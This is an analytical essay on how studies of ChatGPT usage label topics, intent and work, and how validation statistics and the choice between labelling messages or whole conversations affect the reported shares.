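If the two labels are equally common and errors are independent, a kappa of 0.66 between readers implies that each is right about 91% of the time and that the majority of three is right 97.5% of the time. If the majority is right with probability $Q$ and the classifier with probability $m$, the classifier's kappa against the majority is $(2m-1)(2Q-1)$. A perfect classifier would score 0.95, and one as accurate as a single reader would score 0.77. On these assumptions, the classifier's 0.83 means that it is slightly more accurate than a single reader. This is only a rough guide, because real labels are not equally common and real readers tend to misjudge the same messages.

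By the same arithmetic, the test can barely distinguish a good classifier of interaction quality from a bad one, because the readers' own labels are so unreliable. A human kappa of 0.13 implies that each reader chooses correctly between two labels 68% of the time. A perfect classifier would reach a kappa of only about 0.52 against the majority label of three such readers, and one as good as a single reader would reach 0.19. The classifier's reported kappa is 0.14, a little below that.

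Weak results are common for labels of this sort. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two authors judged whether 300 WildChat conversations had been completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, and the model's kappa was 0.29 with one author and 0.12 with the other. On inspection, the model's labels seemed mostly to reflect whether the user had brought a task concrete enough to be finished. Transcripts usually don't show whether users were happy with what they got.

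Chatterji and colleagues (2025) report that Asking messages consistently get higher satisfaction ratings than Doing messages. Random errors in the rating would tend to hide such a difference, but the errors may not be random. For example, a user who gets an answer to a question might be more likely to type "thanks" than one who copies an email and leaves. The paper also finds the difference in users' direct feedback, which is better evidence.

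Comparing the kappa among human annotators with the kappa between the model and those annotators helps show whether a distinction is hard to label or the model is bad at labelling it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a classifier that separates collaborative messages from directive ones, a distinction similar to Asking and Doing. Three annotators who labelled 100 messages reached a kappa of 0.506 among themselves, but the model reached only 0.269 against their consensus. By the arithmetic above, a model as reliable as one annotator would have scored about 0.63, so the model did badly even allowing for how hard people found the distinction.

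Much of the difficulty with the work label may come from missing information about the user's job. *When Less Is More* (2026) reports a check of a similar label on 1,000 queries from a platform whose logs include this information. Three annotators who saw it sorted the queries as clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal. Their kappa with each other was 0.872, and the model's kappa against their majority label was 0.815. The model agreed with human labels about as well as the model in the 2025 study did, but the annotators agreed with each other much more than that study's readers did. The two sets of queries also differ, so job information may not explain the whole difference in human agreement.

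Agreement scores like these don't rule out systematic error. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) validated a classifier of use tasks with two human reviewers. Kappa was 0.605 across the humans and the model together, and 0.743 between the model and the human consensus. The paper calls its reliability comparable to or better than that of Chatterji and colleagues, and concludes that the disagreements reflect real ambiguity and not systematic error. But reviewers and a model can share a habit, such as treating every question about a school subject as teaching, and agree closely while all misreading what the user wanted. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Common Law Annotations* that high agreement between annotators is not enough to ensure that labels are valid or reproducible.

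### Errors that do not cancel

A category's share is accurate only if the model wrongly includes as many messages as it wrongly leaves out, and kappa doesn't show whether these errors balance. A model could reach a kappa of 0.83 on the work label with balanced errors, or with nearly all its errors being work messages labelled as non-work.

The blog Thoughtful Technologist gave the work prompt an invented conversation that was about work throughout but ended with a casual remark, and the model answered 0 (not work). The blog concludes that a final "thanks" gets the whole conversation misclassified. That overstates the problem, since the study labelled one randomly chosen message from each conversation, and that message is seldom the closing remark. But closing remarks in non-work conversations rarely look like work, so no opposite error offsets this one, and the measured work share is slightly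 too low.

The Expressing label may have a larger problem. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), which later tested the intent labels on whole conversations, found a recall of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.35 for this category. At those rates, a true share of 10% would be measured as about 22%. The 2025 study labelled single messages, so its 11% may not be inflated to the same degree, but it is probably also too high. People often mention a feeling while making a request, and a model can label the message by the feeling instead of the request.

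### From public chats to private ones

These problems would matter less if human readers had labelled a few hundred randomly chosen ChatGPT messages. The team could then have measured the model's error rates and corrected the shares. For the work label, the corrected share is $w = (w' - f)/(r - f)$, where $w'$ is the share of messages the model labels as work, $r$ is the fraction of work messages it labels as work, and $f$ is the fraction of non-work messages it labels as work. Error rates from WildChat can be used instead only if the model makes the same mistakes on both kinds of chat.

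WildChat has a very different mix of messages from OpenAI's own data. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied the 2025 study's prompts to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. They labelled 61% of them as work and 75% as Doing, compared with worldwide figures of 37% and 40% from OpenAI's Signals. In samples of 8,000 WildChat conversations from other countries, the work share ranged from 41% for the United Kingdom to 84% for China. Part of the gap with Signals may come from the method, since Ma and colleagues count academic activity as work and label whole conversations, but this can't easily explain the 35-point difference in Doing.

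The bias in the measured share of Doing messages depends on the true share, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of Doing messages and wrongly labels 15% of all other messages as Doing. It would underestimate a true share of 75% as 67.5%, but overestimate a true share of 40% as 43%. Someone who relied only on the WildChat result to correct the ChatGPT figure would therefore adjust it in the wrong direction.

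The error rates probably also differ between public and private chats. Most WildChat conversations contain only one message, so unless the team picked out longer threads, its check seldom tested how well the model uses earlier messages, and a label in a long private thread can depend entirely on those. People who know that a stranger may read their words may also write about their marriages differently, or not at all. Validating on public chats was a reasonable way to keep private ones unread, but it leaves the accuracy of the personal categories largely unknown.

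Ma and colleagues reused the prompts for the work, intent and topic labels without validating the labels again, because the original study had already done so. That study used 149 items to test labels for messages, but Ma and colleagues apply the labels to conversations. They also added a label for the part of Australian life that a conversation concerned, and tested it against human readings of 100 conversations, with a kappa of 0.715.

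## What changes when a whole conversation gets one label

The 2025 study labels one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context, which David Deming has described as a middle ground. A whole conversation gives the most context, but many users keep very long threads that move between subjects, and no single label would fit those.

Researchers outside OpenAI also have to think about cost. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the 24 topics to 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In an earlier manuscript on the same data, they explain that labelling every message would cost about six times as much, because a typical conversation has about six turns. They gave each conversation one topic instead, and argued that little would be lost because people start a new chat when they switch tasks.

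That can be true alongside what Deming says about users, even though the two sound like opposites. Imagine 99 conversations of three messages each, each on a single subject, and one thread of 300 messages on many subjects. In this example, 99% of conversations have a single subject, but about half of all messages are in the mixed thread. Deming gives no figure for how many people keep such threads.

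The 2025 study took only one message per conversation, so it gives more weight to people who start more conversations. Someone who keeps everything in one thread could contribute at most one label, while someone who opens a new chat for every question could contribute dozens. If these two groups use ChatGPT for different things, the published shares overrepresent the second group's uses.

### Five rules for one conversation

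Suppose a student pastes an essay into ChatGPT and sends five messages in the same thread. The labels below follow the sample messages in the 24-topic prompt. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reprints that prompt and applies it to conversations that people shared through public links.

| Message | Topic | Topic group | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve my essay | Edit or Critique Provided Text | Writing | Doing |
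| What does this term mean? | Specific Info | Seeking Information | Asking |
| Explain the theory | Tutoring or Teaching | Practical Guidance | Asking |
| Translate the abstract | Translation | Writing | Doing |
| I'm nervous about the deadline | Relationships and Personal Reflection | Self-Expression | Expressing |

There are at least five reasonable ways to label the thread as a whole:

| Rule | Topic | Topic group |
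|---|---|---|
| First message | Edit or Critique Provided Text | Writing |
| Random message | Any of the five, 20% each | Writing 40%, the other three 20% each |
| Majority of messages | Five-way tie | Writing, with two messages of five |
| Main purpose, judged from the whole | Probably Edit or Critique Provided Text | Probably Writing |
| All labels that apply | All five | All four |

Labelling a conversation by its first message takes little effort and no judgement, but it ignores everything that comes later, such as a worry the user raises after half an hour of editing. It also favours whatever people tend to open with. If someone types "hello" and waits for a reply before asking about a tax form, the whole conversation is labelled Greetings and Chitchat.

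Labelling a conversation by a randomly chosen message gives later requests a chance to determine the label. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and preferred it to always taking the first prompt. The label is close to useless for describing a particular thread, since the student's essay session has a 60% chance of counting as something other than Writing. Over many conversations, though, the effects of the random choice average out, as in the 2025 study, and none of the other single-label rules guarantees that.

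The majority rule is less safe than it looks. Writing is the most common group here with only two messages of five, a plurality that depends on one debatable label. A student who asks what a term means may want a fact or a lesson. If the model labels that message Tutoring or Teaching, that topic becomes the most common in the thread, and Practical Guidance ties with Writing among the groups. The intent labels are already tied, with two messages Asking and two Doing, and the Expressing label is lost however a researcher breaks the tie.

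Labelling a conversation by its main purpose comes closest to how people talk about their chats. Most readers would say the student wanted help finishing an essay, but a teacher might say the student was trying to understand the theory and the editing was incidental. The label depends on what the reader takes the purpose to be, which isn't always clear from the text.

For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with a language model and privately noted why they sent messages and what they thought of the replies. One participant's question about preparing for a trip read like a generic travel query, but their note showed that they were anxious and had little experience of travelling abroad. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. A user's purpose can also change during a conversation, and *Taxonomy of User Needs and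 Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) points out that users refine their goals over several turns.

Applying every label that fits keeps all five topics but loses their proportions, so a remark about a deadline counts as much as the essay. One remedy is to split each conversation into fractions. Counts and colleagues do this when they match conversations to work activities, giving each of a conversation's $k$ activities a weight of $1/k$. With a two-level list like OpenAI's, the result depends on whether the researcher splits the conversation before or after grouping its topics. Writing gets two-fifths of the student's thread if the thread is divided among its five topics, but a quarter if it is divided among its four groups.

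Researchers can also adopt a sixth rule without noticing, which is to label the conversation by its ending. The topic prompt's instruction to choose the topic most relevant to the last message makes sense when that message is the item to be labelled. If someone pastes in a whole conversation and leaves the instruction unchanged, the essay session becomes Relationships and Personal Reflection. The version of the prompt in *ShareChat* adds an instruction to skip purely social turns such as "thank you". That would help with polite endings, but the essay session ends with a remark about being nervous, which isn't purely social.

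### Small uses and large ones

The choice of rule matters most for uses that tend to come up in passing. Imagine 100 conversations of five messages each, all about writing, except that in ten of them one later message is about the user's feelings. The share for feelings is then:

- 2% of messages, and also 2% on average under the random rule
- 0% of conversations by first message
- 0% of conversations by majority
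- 10% of conversations under the rule that applies all labels

A topic's share of messages can differ from its share of conversations without either figure being wrong. If every conversation has $n$ messages and a topic makes up a share $s$ of all messages, the share of conversations that contain the topic is between $s$ and $ns$ (or 100%, if that is smaller). It is lowest when the topic fills every conversation it appears in, and highest when its messages are spread across as many conversations as possible.

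The 2025 study put 1.9% of messages under Relationships and Personal Reflection. That could mean that about 2% of conversations are entirely personal and the rest never are, or, if each conversation has five messages, that 9.5% of conversations contain one personal message. Both patterns would produce the same 1.9%, although they are quite different ways of confiding in a chatbot.

A study that gives each conversation its most common label will tend to find use more concentrated in large categories than a study of messages does, even if both label every message correctly. If every conversation consisted of three writing messages and two factual questions, Writing would be 60% of messages but 100% of conversations.

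### Why length matters

A category's share of conversations can also differ widely from its share of messages even when every rule gives the same labels. Suppose a sample has eight fact-finding conversations of two messages each and two writing conversations of twelve messages each. Each conversation stays in one category, so every rule labels it the same way. Writing makes up 20% of conversations (2 of 10) but 60% of messages (24 of 40).

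To get the general relation, let conversation $i$ have $n_i$ user messages, of which a fraction $f_i$ are on the topic, and let $\bar n$ be the average number of messages. The topic's share of all messages is the average of $n_i f_i$ divided by $\bar n$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. So

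$$S_{\text{msg}} = S_{\text{conv}} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, f)}{\bar n}$$

where $S_{\text{conv}}$ is again the average of $f_i$. In the example, the average length is 4 and the covariance is 1.6, so the gap is 1.6 / 4, or 40 percentage points.

If each conversation has only one topic, the formula becomes simpler. Let $L_k$ be the average length of conversations on topic $k$. Then

$$S_{\text{msg},k} = S_{\text{conv},k}\,\frac{L_k}{\bar n} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{conv},k} = \frac{S_{\text{msg},k}/L_k}{\sum_j S_{\text{msg},j}/L_j}$$

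The first equation converts Writing's 20% into 0.20 × 12 / 4 = 60%. The second converts in the opposite direction. Both require the average length of conversations on each topic, so a reader who has only a table of percentages can't convert one kind of share into the other.

The 2025 study counts every conversation equally in its 4.2% share for programming. If programming conversations stay on programming and run twice as long as the others, programming would make up about 8.1% of all messages. If they run three times as long, it would make up about 11.6%. This would explain some of the gap between OpenAI's programming share and the much higher ones from other companies, but not nearly all of it.

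Conversation lengths vary enough for this to matter. *ShareChat* counts a user message and its reply as one turn, and its shared ChatGPT conversations have a mean of 5.28 turns but a median of only 2. The shorter half of the conversations therefore holds at most about 19% of the turns.

Yan and colleagues labelled every user message with the 24 topics, so a conversation counts once for each user message in it. In their ChatGPT conversations, 34.2% of messages were Seeking Information and 10.6% were Writing, compared with 21.3% and 28.1% in the 2025 study. The difference may not be due to this weighting, because people choose which chats to share and may be more willing to share an interesting answer than a cover letter. Yan and colleagues also used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which matched the agreed human labels on 82 of 100 test messages. Across the five chatbots they studied, it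 put an average of 19% of messages in Other/Unknown, about four times the 2025 study's share.

### How often people change the subject

If a conversation has only one user message, every rule gives it the same label, unless the message contains several requests. Otherwise, the choice of rule can affect only conversations with more than one user message, which make up about 40% of WildChat and, judging by the turn counts that Jin and colleagues report, about a third of LMSYS-Chat-1M. These public collections are therefore an easier test of a conversation label than the donated ChatGPT histories, where a typical conversation has about six turns.

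For longer conversations, *ThoughtTrace* has the clearest numbers. Participants recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, each brought two everyday tasks of their own and had ten minutes for each. The team sorted every user message by its relation to what came before:

| Relation to earlier messages | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 25.2% |
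| Completely new request | 12.5% |
| Extends or builds on the previous task | 57.0% |
| Retries or revises the previous task | 2.9% |
| New variation of the previous task | 2.3% |

About one follow-up in six was a completely new request. There was roughly one such follow-up for every two conversations, so at least half of the conversations contained none. On this evidence, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's assumption that people mostly keep to one task per chat is fair for short conversations.

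A single label describes a conversation less well as the conversation gets longer. As a rough model, suppose that each follow-up independently has a one-in-six chance of starting a new task, and that the user never returns to an earlier one. A conversation with $n$ messages then stays on its first task throughout with probability $(5/6)^{n-1}$, which is 58% for four messages and 19% for ten. On average, the first message's label would describe 78% of the messages in a four-message conversation, 50% in a ten-message one and 29% in a twenty-message one.

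The real rate for ChatGPT could be higher or lower. Ten minutes is too short for the kind of thread Deming describes, which someone returns to for months. The tutorial also showed participants how to start a new chat, which some ChatGPT users may never do.

A new request doesn't always mean a new topic, either. Someone who asks for a lasagna recipe and then a pancake recipe has made a new request, but both recipes fall under Cooking and Recipes. The more serious problem is that the topic can also change without a new request. Most of the student's follow-ups about the essay would probably count as extensions of one task, yet each falls under a different topic. Many of OpenAI's topics are tasks rather than subjects, and people often want several things done to the same piece of work. The topic labels could therefore change more often than the subject does, which would make the one-in-six rate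 a poor guide to how often a single topic label fails.

Other studies point to more mixing, though they count different things. Yan and colleagues had a language model list the distinct goals in each shared conversation. The median was two for ChatGPT and Claude, and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, so at least half of the shared ChatGPT conversations had two or more goals. Three of the authors checked 133 of the listed goals and judged 96% of them correct. That check measures precision, so it can't show how many goals the model missed or how often it split one goal in two.

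In office use, Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation on the user's side, and most conversations had more than one. Their list has 332 activities, so it can separate tasks that OpenAI's 24 topics would combine. For the same product, Microsoft has measured intent by giving one label to a random prompt, and work activities by giving several labels to the whole conversation. Because the lists differ, the results can't be compared directly.

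Two further papers describe changes within conversations but do not measure how common they are. In *Amulet* (2025), a manual look at several conversations from collections including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat found that users' intents often changed from one turn to the next. The paper divides intent very finely, with separate types for thanking the assistant, stating a fact and adding background, so a user could change intent several times while working on one paragraph. *Beyond Continuity* (2026), which studies whether language models notice a change of topic, observes that much work on long conversations assumes a coherent topic, although users routinely change topics suddenly.

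### How much context the model sees

The Copilot study also labels single messages using some of the conversation as context. OpenAI's classifier gets the preceding messages, while Microsoft's gets three other user prompts from the same conversation. Counts and colleagues cite "give me 10 more" as an example of a prompt that is ambiguous by itself. The user could want coffee shop names (Creative Ideation in OpenAI's list), practice equations, or recipes. Either kind of context would probably show which. A reply such as "the second one" is harder to interpret from other user prompts alone, because the options are in the assistant's answer.

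More context resolves ambiguity, but it may also pull a message's label towards the rest of the conversation. In the student's thread, a model given only the question about the term could reasonably label it Specific Info. If the model is also given the essay, it might treat the question as part of a lesson and label it Tutoring or Teaching, or even treat it as part of the editing. If this happens, conversations will look more uniform as researchers give the model more of each one, and the measured rate of topic changes will fall without any change in what users do.

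There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report in their earlier manuscript that long prompts made labels unstable in pilot runs, so they used the same 5,000-character limit as OpenAI. This is a useful warning against simply giving a model the whole thread, but it concerns the amount of text, and they don't say how many labels changed.

No study seems to have labelled the same sample of ChatGPT conversations with the 24 topics both by message and as whole conversations. The closest comparison is between the intent labels in the two papers on the donated histories. The earlier manuscript gave each conversation one intent label and found that requests to carry out a task rose from under 20% of conversations in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% by late 2025. The later paper labelled each message, took the majority label, and found no overall growth.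 The change of unit may not be why this headline finding disappeared, because the later paper also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini and redefined Expressing.

The topic figures from the two papers don't help either. The model and the choice of messages shown to it are described differently in each paper, yet the reported shares are the same: 28.8% for Practical Guidance, 22.0% for Seeking Information, 21.5% for Writing and 8.5% for Technical Help. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on all four, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier labels. The match shouldn't be taken as evidence that the topic shares are robust to the method.

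A random sample of 2,000 conversations would be enough to test how often the two methods disagree, and it would avoid the cost of labelling every message in all 202,590. At about six messages each, the sample would need roughly 12,000 message labels, or somewhat more if a few threads are very long, plus 2,000 labels for whole conversations. The same model and category definitions would have to produce both sets, so that only the unit differed. The results would also have to be broken down by length, since an average dominated by two-message chats could hide frequent disagreement in the long ones.

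## Two studies that put the labels on whole conversations

In September 2026, two studies applied the 2025 study's labels to whole conversations on a large scale. One used chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in four countries, and the other used the Australian part of WildChat. Neither compared conversation labels with message labels on the same chats, so the effect of labelling whole conversations instead of messages has to be inferred.

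### Donated histories from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script in their browser removed names and contact details before upload. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. The median participant contributed 60 conversations, and the average was 162. Judging by the published quartiles, the less active half of the participants supplied at most 12% of the conversations, so the results mostly describe heavy users.

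The pair labelled topic and intent differently. For topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini model the first five exchanges of a conversation (each a user message and its reply) and asked it to choose one of the 24 topics. For intent, they labelled each user message separately, with the five preceding turns as context, and gave the conversation the most common label among its messages. When labels tied, the conversation counted partly towards each.

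The pair used OpenAI's published topic prompt, which tells the model to choose the topic most relevant to the last message. If they kept that instruction, a conversation with five or more user messages gets the topic of its fifth message. The student's essay thread from the earlier example would get its topic from the closing remark about nerves, while its intent would be split between Asking and Doing. The study's breakdown of intent by topic may therefore combine labels that describe different parts of the same thread.

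The topic shares look similar to those of Chatterji and colleagues, except for Writing:

| Topic group | Donated conversations, December 2022 to February 2026 | 2025 study, May 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| Seeking Information | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 28.1% |
| Technical Help | 8.5% | 7.5% |

Both columns give every conversation equal weight, so differences in length don't explain the gap in Writing. The different periods covered might explain it, since Writing had already fallen to 24% in OpenAI's data by mid-2025 and the donated histories continue for another eight months.

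The shares in the first column are probably Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's own, but the sentence in which they give them could also be read as quoting OpenAI's. In that sentence they also write that their sample has slightly more writing and less technical help than OpenAI's, which is the opposite of what the table shows. However, the shares match neither the 2025 study's averages nor its mid-2025 values. The pair have released the labels for every conversation, so anyone can check by counting them.

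The study didn't check the topic labels by hand. For the 24 topics, its validation summary lists only a comparison with OpenAI's published shares. That comparison can't detect wrong labels if the errors cancel out, and a real difference between these users and OpenAI's would look like a labelling error. The resemblance to OpenAI's figures also can't count as an independent finding, because the study already uses it to test the labels.

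### What the broad groups hide

To see what the taxonomy misses, the pair also had a program group conversations by similarity, separately for each country. It produced between 36 and 53 clusters per country. Language models drafted and judged the cluster names, and the researchers reviewed them. Several of the clusters correspond to one of OpenAI's 24 topics:

| Cluster | Share of the country's conversations | Nearest OpenAI topic |
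|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Brazil 9.2%, India 8.0% | Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care |
| Urdu-English translation | Pakistan 7.2% | Translation |
| Current affairs | Nigeria 7.0% | Specific Info |
| Online earning | Pakistan 5.9%, India 5.7% | None |
| Self-reflection and emotional conversations | Brazil 5.5% | Relationships and Personal Reflection |
| Religious questions | Among the top 15 clusters in Nigeria and Pakistan | None |

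Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that a fixed global taxonomy flattens local uses such as these, which is true of the broad groups. "Practical Guidance" doesn't show that Brazilians in the sample often ask about their health. The 24 topics show more. Brazil also has the highest share for the health topic, and Pakistan has the highest share for Translation. For these two uses, most of the flattening comes from publishing only the group totals, though the topics still can't show which languages people translate between.

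Religion and online earning are better evidence against the list itself. A question about a religious duty could fall under Tutoring or Teaching, Specific Info, or Relationships and Personal Reflection, depending on its wording, and no regrouping of the 24 topics would bring such questions together. The same is true of the requests when someone who wants to make money from YouTube videos asks for channel ideas, a script and an explanation of how advertising pays.

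The study recruited its participants on a site where people earn money online, which the two researchers acknowledge probably inflated the online-earning clusters. The size of those clusters is therefore weak evidence about Indians or Pakistanis in general.

A missing cluster is also weak evidence that a use is absent. Religion is not a separate theme in the Brazilian conversations, yet one of those the researchers describe begins with a verse of scripture. Even a common use can lack its own cluster if the program spreads it over others, and a fixed list has the same problem.

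### Checking purpose and intent

One author checked two of the labels by reading about 50 conversations from each country without seeing the model's labels. Dropping ambiguous cases left 194 conversations for comparing the author's labels with the model's.

The purpose label uses a prompt from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, to sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use. It did well, matching the reader's label in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The intent label matched in 81% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. These scores are probably a little high because they exclude the ambiguous cases. The study also had only one reader, so it can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

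The reader used English translations of conversations in Portuguese and Urdu. Translation doesn't seem to explain the lower intent score, since Brazil had the highest kappa of the four countries (0.72) and Nigeria the lowest (0.44), though with 50 conversations per country, chance could account for much of the difference.

Even the better label, purpose, has errors that affect a headline result. The study puts work at 20.8% of conversations and coursework at 19.6%, and concludes that they are about equally common. But of the roughly 23 errors in the purpose label, 15 were personal conversations that the model labelled as work. If the checked conversations are typical, the study overstates work by about 4 percentage points if all the other errors were missed work conversations, and by about 8 if none were. Work's true share would then be roughly 13% to 17%, and coursework, which the model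 labelled very accurately, would be more common than work among these users.

The main problem with the intent label is the Expressing category. Its precision was 0.35, so the reader gave a different label to about two-thirds of the conversations the model labelled Expressing. Its recall was 0.78, so the model found most of the conversations the reader labelled Expressing.

By the end of the period, about a fifth of conversations in each country had the Expressing label. To correct that figure, multiply it by precision and divide by recall:

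$$20\% \times \frac{0.35}{0.78} \approx 9\%$$

In a thousand conversations, the model would label 200 as Expressing, and 70 of those labels would be right. Those 70 are 78% of the conversations that are really Expressing, so there are about 90 of these.

This holds only if precision and recall were the same at the end of the period as in the check. Precision is more likely to have changed, because it depends on how common a category is. When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

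The measured share of Expressing rose from a few percent to a fifth over the three years, so a random sample from the whole period would contain less of it than the final months did. The published scores also suggest that Expressing made up less than a fifth of the checked conversations. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. With those scores, if the classifier had labelled a fifth of the checked conversations as Expressing, its overall accuracy would have been at most 0.79, but it was 0.81.

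Suppose instead that it labelled 20 of the 194 as Expressing and was right about 7, out of 9 real cases. That fits the reported precision and recall. The false-alarm rate is then 13 out of 185, or 7%. If recall and this rate stay fixed, rather than precision, the corrected share at the end of the period is

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.07}{0.78 - 0.07} \approx 18\%$$

The same check can therefore support a correction to 9% or to 18%, depending on which error rate carries over. Neither assumption fits perfectly. If the false-alarm rate had been a constant 7%, the measured share would have stayed above 7%, but that share started at only a few percent. False alarms evidently became more common over time, so 18% looks too high. However, all of these rates are very uncertain if the check contained only about nine real cases.

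The study's finding that the same people became more expressive has the same weakness. Among 449 users, the Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The 95% interval is 12.0 to 15.3 points, but it covers only the variation between users. If the true share was always 45% of the measured one, as in the first correction, the real rise was about 6 points.

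### Disclosure and request in one conversation

The false alarms probably occur because people tell ChatGPT something personal and ask for help in the same conversation. One of the authors read 100 conversations labelled Expressing from each country. In nearly all of them, the user also asked for information or advice, or asked ChatGPT to do a task.

One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. Another listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A Nigerian user asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying. In each case a good answer depends on the personal details, so a general account of age gaps or refunds would be much less useful.

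The way the study combines messages can turn such conversations into Expressing even if the model labels every message correctly. Imagine that someone types four messages:

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| We've been together for two years but live in different cities | Expressing |
| My parents found out last week and they're furious | Expressing |
| I can't stop thinking about it | Expressing |
| Should I tell my partner what they said? | Asking |

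The majority label is Expressing. A person reading the whole thread would more likely see a request for advice with three messages of background and label it Asking. Some of the low precision may therefore come from comparing two rules rather than from the model misreading messages, and a better model wouldn't fix that part.

The change of definition probably adds to the problem. In the original prompt, Expressing is whatever neither asks for information nor requests a task, so a message that asks a question can't be Expressing, however personal it is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella define Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put whatever is left over in a new category, Other. With their wording, "I've had chest pains since Monday, should I see a doctor?" fits both Asking and Expressing, because it contains a question and a statement. But the new category should also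 take some messages out of Expressing, such as a bare "ok". The changes could raise or lower the share of Expressing overall, so the study's figure of about a fifth shouldn't be compared directly with the 11% in the 2025 study.

The classifier selected the 400 conversations in the close reading, so they are biased too. Going by the classifier's precision in the check, a reader would label roughly 260 of them differently, so it isn't surprising that most contained a request. But a reader would still label about 140 as Expressing, and if nearly all 400 contained a request, most of those 140 must have as well. Disclosure and request therefore do overlap, even if the growth in Expressing is partly an effect of labelling.

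The pair conclude that safety evaluations that test emotional support and task completion separately will miss conversations that involve both, and these may carry the most risk. The argument is the same whether the true share of Expressing is 9% or 18%, because a single intent label per conversation hides the overlap by dropping either the disclosure or the request.

### The Australian part of WildChat

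Ma and colleagues took the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M whose metadata gave Australia as the country, from April 2023 to July 2025. They ran OpenAI's prompts for topic, intent and work on them and compared the results with Signals, OpenAI's regular statistics on ChatGPT messages. The differences are large:

| Label | Australian WildChat conversations | Signals messages, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
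| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Self-Expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Practical Guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |

The paper suggests that Australians may use ChatGPT more for getting tasks done than people elsewhere do. But the two columns cover different users, one counts conversations while the other counts messages, and the model may have applied the labels differently. Any of these differences could produce a gap, and the paper has enough detail to test some of them.

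### Are these typical Australian users?

In *What's for dinner?*, an article for the news agency AAP, Dudley-Nicholson quotes OpenAI Australia's head of communications, Chloe Browne, as saying that practical how-to advice is the biggest category of use in Australia. In the WildChat sample, however, How-To Advice makes up only 5.7% of conversations, and Practical Guidance as a whole ranks fourth among the topic groups. Browne was commenting on a survey of more than 1,000 adults, and may have been relying on it rather than on chat logs. In a survey, a person who asks one cooking question a month counts as much as someone who asks one every day. Still, the contrast makes it harder to attribute the low share of Practical Guidance to Australian habits.

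The languages in the sample are also unexpected. English accounts for 60.7% of conversations, followed by Persian with 11.3%, about twice the share of Chinese. Yoruba, a West African language, has 3.1%. A few very active people could explain this, as could users elsewhere whose internet traffic passed through Australia. Another of the study's classifiers labelled only 1,288 conversations (3.4%) as clearly about Australia. People who live there may have no reason to mention it, but there is still very little in the text to confirm where the users live.

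Self-Expression shows most clearly how the sample's make-up can affect the totals. It was generally below 10% of conversations through 2023 and most of 2024, not far from the Signals figure. It then rose from 13.7% in December 2024 to 34.0% in January 2025 and 60.1% in June. Ma and colleagues interpret the increase as users broadening what they do with ChatGPT, but habits don't usually change that much in a month. A small number of people or automated programs sending greetings to a free chatbot would produce the same pattern, and another analysis of the same WildChat release found that a few thousand addresses sent 677,000 conversations. Counting the addresses that sent the 2025 Self-Expression conversations would show which explanation is right. Without the 2025 months, the gap with Signals would shrink to a few points at most.

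The team's WildChat samples from four other countries are a more direct test for the work label. The work share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. The classifier and unit are the same throughout, so the 43-point range must come mostly from differences in the conversations. The 24-point gap between Australian WildChat users and ChatGPT users worldwide could easily arise in the same way. The British figure also shows that the classifier doesn't label most conversations as work whatever they contain.

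### Conversations against messages

Signals counts messages and the Australian study counts conversations, but the study also gives the average length of conversations for several topics, which makes a rough conversion possible:

| Topic | Average turns |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or Teaching | 3.13 |
| Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care | 3.13 |
| Relationships and Personal Reflection | 2.96 |
| Creative Ideation | 2.91 |
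| Personal Writing or Communication | 2.57 |
| Translation | 1.35 |
| Greetings and Chitchat | 1.05 |

Three of the four topics in Practical Guidance average about three turns per conversation. If the whole group does too, and the average for all conversations is between 2 and 2.5 turns, then the group's 14.7% share of conversations would be between 18% and 22% of messages. Counting messages instead of conversations would then close between a fifth and a half of the 14-point gap with Signals.

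Because greetings average only 1.05 turns, their share would instead fall by about half if messages were counted rather than conversations. If greetings make up most of Self-Expression, the unit of counting explains much of the gap in that category too, but if the category is mainly personal reflection, changing the unit would widen the gap.

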